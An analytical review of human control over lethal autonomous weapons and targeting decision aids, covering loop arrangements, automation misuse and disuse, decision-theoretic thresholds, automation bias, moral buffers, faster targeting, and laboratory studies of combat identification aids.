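# Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Risk of Harm to Operators and Civilians

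## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the people they can harm

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. More recent designs search with cameras and image-recognition software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without a radio link.

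Each of these weapons still has an operator, meaning the person who activates it, supervises it, can stop it or approves its targets. States disagree about which autonomous weapons to ban, but Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that they broadly agree that people must keep some control, whatever the degree of autonomy. Much then depends on how well the operator judges when to trust the weapon. An operator who trusts it too readily may let it kill civilians or friendly troops, while one who trusts it too little may not use it against an attack it would have stopped, and people may die as a result, including the operator. To show that human control works, a military would need an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence would have to cover the operator's behaviour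 as well as the weapon's.

Governments have argued for years over where autonomy begins. In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva settled on a working description. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by the operator. The chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous even if its owners keep a person in charge of every shot. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that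 an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. For the study of reliance, the mode in use matters more than the capability because it determines what the operator has to do.

The boundary can also move during an attack. An operator who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation has chosen the target. But if the formation scatters before the drones arrive and the drones start hunting for single tanks, it is no longer clear, as noted in Just Security, that anyone chose the tanks the drones destroy.

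A decision aid is software that identifies or recommends targets but leaves the attack to a person or another weapon. Puscas gives the example of a machine-learning system that detects and classifies a target, then shows it to a person who decides whether to engage. Parts of such a system run autonomously, but it is not an autonomous weapon.

### Where a person can act in an engagement

Suppose a battery of interceptor missiles guards an airbase, and an object appears at the edge of its radar's range, closing fast. To detect the object, the radar has to distinguish it from birds, rain and ground clutter. To identify it, software compares its speed, height and heading with stored profiles, checks whether it answers an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, and attaches a label such as "attack drone" or "airliner". The next steps are the decision to attack or hold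 fire, the launch, and an assessment of what the missile hit. Armed forces divide this sequence into more steps. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, lists the steps for fast-moving targets as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

With a human in the loop, no attack happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation. The US Department of Defense calls weapons of the "in the loop" kind semi-autonomous and counts the other arrangements as autonomous. Applied to the airbase, they leave a person the following openings:

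| Stage | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Sets the area, the target types and the confidence a match must reach | The same | The same, with no later chance to correct it |
| Detect | Can study the radar picture and look elsewhere | Can watch the picture | None |
| Identify | Can check the label against other information | Can check it if time allows | None |
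| Decide | Approves or refuses; without approval nothing fires | Can veto; without a veto the weapon fires | None |
| Fire | Can abort, if the missile allows it | Can abort, if the missile allows it | None |
| Assess | Judges the result before approving another shot | Judges the result and can halt further shots | Can review whatever record survives |

The supervised arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, doubtful or overloaded, a battery with a human in the loop leaves the base undefended, while one with a human on the loop fires at whatever the software has labelled hostile, including a friendly jet. Armed forces accept the risk of mistaken fire where attacks come too quickly for an operator to approve each shot. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons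 in the United States, exempts supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they target objects such as missiles and drones to defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. US policy also has no general requirement for a human in the loop (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

Even when people are out of the loop, they make many of the targeting decisions in advance. The Lieber Institute essay explains that, for the Harpy, people decide that active enemy radars are military targets, build the library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. The weapon then finds a particular emitter, compares it with the library and dives, or breaks off if the radar falls silent. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, leaves more to the machine because it matches camera images against learned features that stand in for the legally relevant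 ones. Sari argues that a person can determine beforehand that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that the vehicle the sensor later picks out will be a launcher rather than an ice-cream van.

This is why research on decision aids applies only in part to autonomous weapons. In both cases a person has to judge how far to trust a machine's classification, and Puscas argues that lessons from older, more predictable automation remain useful because operators face much the same problems. But someone using a decision aid judges one target at a time, often with minutes or hours to look for other evidence, and a lapse usually means that no attack takes place. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to notice that something is wrong and interrupt the weapon, perhaps within seconds. Someone who launches a Harpy decides once, in advance, to rely on every match it will make. Experiments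 in which volunteers accept or reject recommendations on a screen measure the use of decision aids well, the supervisor's task less well, and the decision to launch hardly at all.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 the human-automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley named the errors people make in relying on automation, and researchers still use their terms. They defined misuse as over-reliance, which occurs when a person relies on automation though their own judgement would have served better. Even a conscientious soldier who follows orders can misuse a weapon in this sense. Sometimes misuse takes the form of poor monitoring. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let a faulty navigation system take them off course for a day or more, until the ship ran aground. At other times misuse distorts a decision. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept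 a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

Disuse is the opposite error. People ignore automation or switch it off when they would have done better to rely on it, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and they attribute many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is. Even if an air-defence radar almost never misses an attack, its alarm may sound mostly for birds and friendly aircraft in a month with few attacks, and its crew will learn to discount it. A related tendency, algorithm aversion, can occur without false alarms. It leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as a person's or better.

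Their third term, abuse, means that designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. An example would be a battery whose crew must watch an empty screen for eight hours and then veto a mistaken launch within ten seconds. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may have begun with a design decision made years earlier, and retraining the operator will not necessarily prevent another error.

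An armed force wants its operators' reliance on the machine to be calibrated, meaning that they rely on it more where it is more reliable and less where it is less reliable. A single outcome seldom shows whether they do. If an operator approves a target that turns out to be a school bus, the operator has accepted the machine's error, but this was misuse only if the operator's own judgement would have been better with the same time and information. Deciding this requires knowing something about how people perform without the machine.

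Soldiers can make the same kind of mistakes as autonomous weapons. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, and his men engaged the wrong location. One Ranger suffered a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly cost another his eyesight. No autonomous weapon was involved, and Ramos had made the obvious checks and found that all his sources agreed.

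Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he doubts that any amount of data will let a machine judge which. His account is one officer's memory of one day, told in support of keeping people in charge, so it cannot establish how often unaided soldiers make mistakes or whether a machine would have done better. It does show that soldiers make mistakes too. A weapon that sometimes hits the wrong people may hit fewer or more of them than the soldiers it replaces, and finding out requires measuring both.

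### Who can be harmed

Ramos's platoon came under friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake. Civilians are also at risk. In June 2026, when the White House ordered a quick revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, Senator Gallego's office asked how the department would protect American servicemembers, allied militaries and civilians in host nations.

An operator who supervises the air-defence battery from the airbase could be killed if a drone gets through. A colleague who supervises it from another country doesn't face that risk and may weigh a missed drone differently. Troops nearby share the operator's danger but have no say in how the battery is used, and a weapon that attacks ground targets could also mistake them for the enemy. Allied aircrew depend on being correctly identified every time they fly through the battery's field of fire. Civilians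 could be harmed if the software mislabels their airliner or if debris from a successful interception falls on them. If the battery protects a city, they could also be harmed when it holds fire.

The law of armed conflict limits civilian harm mainly through two rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and other military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify what the target is. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

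Civilians can die as collateral damage or because an attacker mistakes them for a military target. Collateral damage is incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on a military target. A commander who bombs an ammunition store, expecting the blast to kill someone in the house next door, has foreseen that death and must weigh it, and the attack may be lawful. A commander who bombs a wedding party in the belief that it is a militia convoy does not weigh the guests' deaths, because the commander does not know they are civilians. Such a mistake is not automatically a crime. The Lieber Institute essay cites the appeal judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, in which the test was what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific target on the information available. Over-reliance on a machine leads most directly to mistaken attacks,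 when an operator accepts a false label. It can also distort the weighing of collateral damage if nobody checks the software's estimate of how many civilians are nearby. A casualty count that combines these deaths does not show which error, if any, the operators made.

A change that lowers the risk to one group can raise it for another. Suppose that a missile battery defending a base nearly shoots down an allied jet, and its commander orders that no missile may be launched without an operator's approval. This makes aircrew safer but people on the base less safe, because in a massed attack some drones will arrive while the operator is still checking others. The same conflict appears when lawyers ask how an autonomous weapon could comply with the law after launch. Handing control back to a person before each attack slows the weapon so much that the Lieber Institute essay calls this "operationally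 self-defeating". That is a fair description for a weapon that intercepts missiles, but too strong for one that has hours to search for its target, when a minute's delay may matter little. Programming the weapon to break off whenever civilians or their property might suffer makes it less useful, which can also endanger people. If a Harpy breaks off its dive at a radar, the radar keeps working, and the next aircrew to fly there will face the missiles it guides.

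Some improvements make everyone safer. A sensor that distinguishes drones from jets more reliably can reduce both mistaken attacks and missed ones, and so might a warning that reports contradict each other, which Ramos did not have. When the equipment stays the same and only the readiness to fire changes, making one group safer puts another at greater risk. How much greater depends on how well the operator and machine together can tell a threat from a friend, and on how often real threats appear. A rule of engagement may therefore reduce civilian deaths but increase deaths in the unit that follows it, and counting only one of the two in a study will make the rule look like a clear success or a clear failure.

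## Models of how over-reliance and under-reliance cause harm

Nobody can call an operator's reliance on a machine excessive without some idea of how much reliance would have been right. Decision theory offers a simple benchmark. Suppose an operator is looking at a person on a screen and puts the probability that this person is an enemy at p. Let W stand for the harm of a wrongful attack, meaning an attack on someone the law protects, such as a civilian, a medic or a soldier who has surrendered. Let M stand for the harm of missing an enemy. Attacking then carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, and holding fire carries an expected harm of p × M. Attacking is the less harmful choice only if

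p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed enemy, the operator should attack only when more than 90% sure that the target is an enemy. If the two harms are equal, this threshold drops to 50%. It can also change from one minute to the next. An air-defence crew may be right to fire at an object that is probably a large bird, because a wasted missile is a small loss compared with a drone hitting a crowded barracks. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, similarly defines misuse as relying on the machine when ignoring it would have brought the larger gain or the smaller loss, and disuse as ignoring the machine when relying on it would have done so.

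The formula weighs protected lives against military gain, so a large enough gain would justify any number of wrongful attacks. Under the law of armed conflict, the rule of distinction forbids aiming at civilians whatever the gain. The formula also treats p as fixed, while the law requires operators to do everything feasible to verify a target. An operator who is 92% sure, and who could become 99% sure by letting a surveillance drone circle once more, has passed the threshold but has not met that requirement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an armed force cannot excuse missing precautions by citing a shortage of time that it deliberately created.

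A single probability also hides several judgements. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of a decision aid into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Whether members of an organisation are lawful targets is a legal question. Whether a particular man is a member, and whether he is the person now entering the building, are questions of fact, and software can get either wrong. On proportionality, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* argues that the duties of constant care and precaution come before any weighing of civilian harm and continue during it, and criticises a habit, dating back to the Vietnam War, of turning such judgements into numbers. The threshold is therefore a way to judge reliance, and an attack that passes it may still be unlawful.

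### One aid in two places

A hypothetical decision aid labels people seen by a drone's camera as enemies or protected people, and it labels 90% of each group correctly. An army first uses it along a front line, where the camera sees 900 enemies and 100 protected people. The aid flags 810 of the enemies and 10 of the protected people as enemies. The army then uses it in a town, where the camera sees 100 enemies and 900 protected people, and the aid flags 90 of each as enemies.

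One operator approves an attack on every person the aid flags. Another assesses each person without relying on the aid, is right 72% of the time, and approves an attack only when they agree with the aid's flag. The table compares the results for both operators with those of never firing. The last column counts a missed enemy as 1 and a wrongful attack as 9.

| Place and rule | Enemies engaged | Protected people attacked | Total harm |
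|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, approve every flag | 810 | 10 | 180 |
| Front line, operator must agree | 583 | 3 | 342 |
| Front line, hold all fire | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Town, approve every flag | 90 | 90 | 820 |
| Town, operator must agree | 65 | 25 | 262 |
| Town, hold all fire | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On the front line, the independent check spares about 7 protected people and leaves about 227 more enemies free to shoot at the operator's unit. This is disuse by the benchmark, because a person flagged there has an almost 99% chance of being an enemy, and about a 97% chance even when the operator disagrees with the flag. The veto would reduce total harm only if a wrongful attack were more than 31.5 times as bad as a missed enemy. Some people would set the ratio higher, and by their values the veto is good judgement.

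In the town, a flagged person is as likely to be a non-enemy as an enemy, so approving every flag is gross misuse. The operator's check helps a great deal, but when aid and operator agree, the person is an enemy only 72% of the time, well short of the 90% threshold. The least harmful rule is therefore to hold fire until better evidence arrives. A second opinion would have to be right 90% of the time for agreement to reach the threshold.

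The aid is 90% accurate in both places. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, but an operator could not tell from it whether to believe a flag. An operator who had correctly learned to approve flags on the front line would, after a transfer to the town, attack as many protected people as enemies.

### Shared errors and larger numbers

The operator's mistakes will often be related to the aid's, and the check will then work less well than it does in the table, which treats them as independent. If the software has linked a phone to the wrong man, an operator who looks at the same phone record will make the same mistake. Suppose that half of the 10 false flags on the front line come from errors the operator shares. The operator still catches 72% of the other five, but wrongful attacks fall only from 10 to between 6 and 7, instead of to 3. If all 10 come from shared errors, the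 operator catches none of them. In either case the operator still lets real enemies go, because the operator's own doubts about them have not changed. The records would show that two sources confirmed every strike, much as all of Ramos's sources agreed before his men fired at the wrong place.

Whether a check is independent depends on where the operator's information comes from. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli commanders evaluating a target must consider the underlying sensor data, intercepted communications, and the timestamps on images. A timestamp can show that a photograph is a week old. An intercept adds less to the check if the software already used it to flag the target.

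If the number of people on the front line grows tenfold with the same mix, the aid flags 8,100 enemies and 100 protected people. If the checks stay as good as before, wrongful attacks rise in proportion, from about 3 to 28. But at ten minutes per check, 8,200 flags take almost 1,370 hours, compared with about 137 hours for 820. If the army adds no staff and allows no more time, each flag gets one minute. An operator who can do nothing useful in a minute will either approve everything, which means 100 wrongful attacks, or leave most enemies unengaged.

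Examining more people may also change the proportion who are enemies. An army that has run out of people to examine at the front may point its cameras at places like the town. If the additional 9,000 people include 900 enemies, the aid flags 810 more enemies and 810 more protected people. If the operator approves every flag, the number of enemies engaged doubles from 810 to 1,620, while wrongful attacks rise from 10 to 820, even though neither the software nor the operator performs any worse.

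### Why the best aid may not make the best team

An army might try to improve these results by adjusting how readily the aid raises a flag. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, measures this readiness separately from the ability to tell enemies from protected people. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the same two measures can describe a person, a machine or both together. They can also be used to calculate the best accuracy the invented operator and aid could achieve together. In the usual version of the theory, where the evidence for each class follows a bell curve of equal width, the pair would be correct at most about 92% of the time, even if they combined everything they know perfectly, compared with 90% for the aid alone.

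Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to study alarms in cockpits, factories and power-plant control rooms. In their model, the machine monitors a noisy signal and raises an alarm when the evidence crosses a set level. The person then examines the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. The signals they monitor are partly correlated, so their errors overlap. Designers usually choose the alarm level that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this level does not give the best performance for the machine and the person together, and that the right level depends on how the person monitors and how much other work they have.

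In the front-line example, with a wrongful attack counted as 9, the aid working alone does best at the setting where it is right 90% of the time about both classes. A more eager setting would flag 95% of the enemies and 18% of the protected people, raising total harm from the aid alone from 180 to about 207. For the team that attacks only when the aid and operator agree, however, the eager setting lowers total harm from 342 to about 330, because the aid flags more enemies for the operator to review and the operator rejects most of the extra false flags. But the operator must now check 873 flags instead of 820, and if the extra work reduces the operator's accuracy from 72% to 70%, total harm rises to about 350, which is worse than under the original setting.

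In this example the aid alone still does better than either team, because a rule that requires agreement discards much of the aid's information. People who can combine the evidence however they like seldom do so ideally either. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests an older account in which people shift their own standard of proof toward the aid's verdict, but by less than they should.

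Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used an online experiment to look for the best way to divide decisions between people and an AI. Participants judged whether statements were true. They gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's predictions for those remaining cases had almost no added benefit.

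Applied to weapons, this arrangement would remove the person from the clearest cases, which a human in the loop is meant to prevent. It also works only if the AI's stated probabilities are correct for the cases at hand. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can readjust them when conditions shift slowly. But when a unit moves from the front line to the town in an afternoon, the probability that a flag is correct falls from 99% to 50%, and the unit may not have enough verified cases to discover this until many people are dead.

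### Why operators rely too much or too little

Unlike the operators in the example, who follow fixed rules, real operators make a new decision each time. Dzindolet and colleagues group the influences on these decisions into cognitive, social and motivational causes.

Automation bias is the cognitive cause of over-reliance. Searching for evidence takes effort, which people can avoid by accepting a verdict already on the screen. The timing of the verdict therefore matters. In experiments where students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier, over-reliance was the more common error when an automated aid gave its verdict before the students reached their own, and under-reliance was more common when the aid's verdict came afterwards.

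The social causes concern trust, which Dzindolet and colleagues treat as a comparison between how reliable operators think the aid is and how reliable they think they are when working by hand. Both perceptions can be wrong, because people tend to expect near-perfect performance from a machine they have not yet used and also tend to overrate themselves. On this account, making an aid more reliable will not make people use it more until they believe it is better than they are. Some also prefer their own judgement because it gives them a feeling of control, or because they feel morally obliged to rely on themselves. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) therefore separates appraisal errors, in which a person misjudges which option is better, from action errors, in which a person knowingly takes the worse one. Better information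 about the aid could correct an appraisal error, but it would do little for an operator who knows the aid is more accurate and still rejects it because they could not accept having let it choose.

The motivational causes of over-reliance resemble those that make people slack off in groups. Operators who feel dispensable make less effort and rely more on the machine. So do those who are tired, bored or busy with other tasks, because each additional check is more of a burden. High stakes have the opposite effect, so Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that disuse might be the greater problem in combat, where misuse "may not exist at all". They mention Gulf War soldiers who told interviewers they had switched their automated systems off.

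This prediction is much weaker than it sounds. Combat raises the stakes, but it also brings the fatigue and competing tasks that the framework links to misuse, and the framework does not establish which influence is stronger. In the same discussion, Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced the disuse in their own experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high stakes produce it. The framework is more useful for deciding what to measure in an operator's situation than for predicting which error the operator will make.

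#### Failing to look and deferring anyway

An operator may accept a mistaken flag without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having seen it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Suppose the aid in the town flags a man, and a video feed shows him unloading groceries with two children. An operator with weak bias never opens the feed. An operator with strong bias watches it, concludes that the man is probably a civilian, and still approves the attack because the software is usually right.

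Making operators open the feed would help against weak bias but may do nothing against strong bias, because an operator with strong bias has already watched it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose alerts that explain why a particular output may be unreliable, and prompts that make the user reflect before accepting it. They recommend both only for tasks without severe time pressure, which excludes much of air defence.

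It is harder to show that strong bias is an error, because people who are unsure of their own judgement may be right to defer to a better one. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the machine's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. Their main example is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts abandoned their own view for the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

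The 38 spoiled estimates do not by themselves prove automation bias. On the front line, an operator who doubts a flag but approves it anyway will sometimes kill a protected person. Each such death would look like strong automation bias, but approval is still the better choice under the benchmark because the flagged person is an enemy 97% of the time. The test for bias is whether deferring does more harm than good over many cases. In the pathology experiment it did slightly more harm, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite is better evidence of bias. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect.

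Jovchevski and colleagues also object to deference on moral grounds that do not depend on error rates. They argue that an operator in the loop owes the people on the screen a justification based on the facts of their case, and that "the system is generally reliable" is not one. They consider a mistaken killing through deference more troubling than the same killing by a weapon to which someone had openly delegated the decision. In their view, operators may still follow the machine, but only after thinking critically about the case. At the front line, this means spending time on flags that an operator following the benchmark would approve at once, and if the enemy is already firing, the delay endangers the operator's unit.

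Neither kind of bias covers an operator who has no real chance to check. For bias to apply, Jovchevski and colleagues require that a person with the right training could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. They therefore do not think automation bias explains why operators reportedly approved targets listed by Lavender, an Israeli decision aid, within seconds. If the operators had no time to verify the targets, the fault lies in how the army used the system. The same applies to the operator who gets one minute per flag after the tenfold increase. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse, and training that operator to be more sceptical would not restore the nine minutes lost per flag.

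#### Moral buffers

An operator may also identify a target correctly but give too little thought to killing. Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can act as a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people feel less responsible for what they do through it. One of her examples is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She distinguishes a moral buffer from moral disengagement, in which people suppress their conscience to do something reprehensible. A buffer can make disengagement easier, but it may arise unintentionally, because the victim is a symbol on a map and the recommendation seems to come from somebody else.

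In the benchmark, a moral buffer lowers the W that the operator feels. If a wrongful attack feels only twice as bad as a missed enemy, instead of nine times as bad, the operator's threshold drops from 90% to 67%. In the town, the chance of an enemy is 72% when the operator and the aid agree. The operator would therefore start approving attacks in those cases and hit 25 protected people, even though everyone reads the evidence as before.

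Most of the evidence for moral buffers comes from other settings. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight. This supports an effect of distance, which artillery crews experienced long before computers. Her evidence that people shift responsibility to machines comes from interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment that provides evidence against this idea. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from a decision aid than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. If the decision aid had made participants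 feel less responsible for the killing, the opposite result would have been more likely.

### Faster targeting and the loss of restraint

In all these models, harm comes from a mistaken decision. Shereshevsky and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that decision aids could greatly increase destruction even if every decision were correct and every strike lawful. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes from conscience or calculation, and sometimes because they could not find or reach them all. Shereshevsky contrasts human analysts who identify 100 targets in a year with software that produces 50 in a day, which would be more than 18,000 a year. As these practical limits disappear, armies come closer to using as much force as the law allows.

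Suppose the invented aid never makes a mistake, every strike satisfies the rule of proportionality, and one bystander dies for every two strikes. An army that carries out 810 strikes kills 405 bystanders, and one that carries out 8,100 kills 4,050. Because lawyers assess proportionality separately for each attack, the tenfold increase need not make any strike unlawful, and a perfectly calibrated operator would approve them all.

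Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, linked AI targeting in Gaza to an erosion of moral restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky extend the question to autonomous weapons in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). A soldier who sees a lawful target can still decide not to shoot, a choice that a weapon attacking whatever matches its settings does not make.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. It holds only if finding targets was what limited the number of strikes. If an army is short of bombs, aircraft or crews, a longer list will not produce more attacks, and commanders might even use it to choose targets with fewer civilians nearby. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) reports that an Israeli tool generated 200 target options within seconds, work that would once have taken many analysts weeks. This is good evidence that software has removed a limit on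 finding targets, but it does not show how many of the 200 the army would have found and struck anyway.

An army can also cause great destruction without such software. An article in War on the Rocks describes the Israeli operations in Gaza in 2008 and 2014 as relying on heavy firepower that harmed many people, though it regards the use of AI in the current war as a "qualitative leap". Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether removing the software would reduce destruction much in a city war between bitter enemies, or whether armies would strike as widely as human analysts allowed. To find out, researchers would need to know how many lawful targets an army had on its list at different times, how many it struck, and what stopped it from striking the others. The argument would have strong support if strikes rose with the length of the list while munitions and orders stayed the same, but it would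 look doubtful if commanders left most of a longer list alone.

The argument also largely omits the people whom additional strikes protect. If faster targeting destroys rocket launchers before they fire, it will save the lives of some soldiers and civilians on the attacker's side.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider making the law stricter for strikes that involve decision aids, either by presuming an attack unlawful when civilian harm exceeds a fixed number or by allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed number would be easier to enforce than the present test of excessive harm, but it would introduce the kind of calculation that critics of quantification want to keep out of the law. Shereshevsky warns that it could also encourage defenders to place more fighters among civilians. And because the stricter rule would apply only when software had helped, an identical strike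 could remain lawful if an analyst had found the target by hand.

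## Laboratory experiments with target-identification aids

Friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress. During the war, American forces marked their vehicles and troops with lights and heat-reflecting tape, but the markings also helped the enemy find them. The US Army then worked on electronic devices that would let soldiers query a target before firing. Much of the laboratory research on how people rely on targeting aids began with these devices.

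*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes a target-identification aid for infantry. A laser on the rifle sends a coded signal, and a radio transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet responds. The device reports "friend" if it receives a valid response and "unknown" if it does not. It cannot identify enemies, so the shooter gets the same "unknown" for an enemy, a civilian, and a friendly soldier whose transponder battery has run out.

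### What "unknown" means

Suppose that one morning a platoon points its rifles at 60 enemies and 40 friends, and every friend has a working transponder. The device reports "unknown" 60 times, and each time the target is an enemy. By the afternoon, a quarter of the transponders have failed. If the platoon meets the same mix of people, the device also reports 10 friends as "unknown", and the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy falls to 86%. In the evening, most of the enemy withdraws and an allied unit with incompatible equipment arrives. The platoon now meets 10 enemies and 90 friends, 30 of whom cannot answer the signal, so the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy is only 25%. If the platoon also meets 30 civilians, the chance falls to 14%.

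The rifles' lasers and receivers worked equally well all day. Kogler cites an estimate that the hardware was close to 99% reliable, but that estimate would not have helped the platoon decide whether to fire at an "unknown". For that, the soldiers would have needed to know how many friends nearby could not answer, and how many enemies and civilians were around.

People also shoot more readily when most of the people they see are enemies, even without an identification aid. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) gave laser guns to 13 adults with limited firearms experience. Every four seconds, a research assistant in a balaclava stepped into a doorway, wearing a cap forwards to signify a friend or backwards for an enemy. When 89% of the appearances were enemies, participants shot 33% of the friends. When 11% were enemies, they shot 1%. The cap was just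 as easy to see in both cases. Participants who fired faster also shot more friends, which suggests that pulling the trigger had become a habit they could not always stop in time.

The platoon might therefore start the evening with both a habit of firing and an outdated idea of what "unknown" means. Wilson and colleagues ran the two mixes as separate tasks, so their experiment does not show how quickly such a habit fades when the mix changes.

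### Students searching for hidden soldiers

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and asked them whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked either alone or with an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time and gave its answer before they gave theirs.

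Students with an aid erred in 27% of the trials in which it was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and in 13% of those in which it was right, which they counted as disuse. Students erred more often when the aid was wrong, regardless of its overall reliability, so the researchers concluded that misuse was more prevalent than disuse.

This measure is seriously flawed because even someone who uses a good aid sensibly will often follow it, and so will make more errors when it is wrong. The table shows how large the gap can be by giving the errors an ideal user would make. This user is a student who is right 80% of the time when working alone and who combines the aid's verdict with their own impression perfectly, according to the usual version of signal detection theory. The calculation assumes that half the slides contain a soldier. For comparison, the last column gives the total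 error rate of someone who erred in 27% of trials when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right.

| Aid is right | Ideal user errs when aid is wrong | Ideal user errs when aid is right | Ideal user's total errors | Total errors at 27% and 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 68% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| 75% of the time | 43% | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| 60% of the time | 27% | 14% | 19% | 19% |

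With all three aids, the ideal user errs more often when the aid is wrong than when it is right, and so would count as misusing them. With the 60% aid, the ideal user's error rates are almost the same as the students'. Someone who had the students' error rates with the 90% aid would be relying on it too little. They would make about 14 errors in 100 slides, while the aid alone would make 10, and about 12 of the 14 would come from rejecting a correct verdict from the aid.

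The calculation does not prove that the students underused the better aid, because the 27% and 13% are averages across the three levels of reliability and the 80% is an assumption about how well the students could see. A higher error rate when the aid is wrong also does not establish misuse by itself. Researchers would need to know how well the same people do alone, and whether the aid's mistakes fall on slides that people find difficult anyway. If the aid fails mostly on the best-hidden soldiers, students will make more errors on those slides even if they ignore it.

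#### When the person judges first

The evidence of under-reliance comes from experiments in which participants saw the aid's decision after making their own. In one that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 83% of participants preferred their own decisions to those of an aid that performed better than they did. This is more convincing evidence of disuse than the 27% is of misuse, because participants who preferred their own decisions were choosing worse ones. However, the preference was about decisions as a whole, and someone who would rather not hand over the task might still use the aid's decision on a slide where they could see only leaves.

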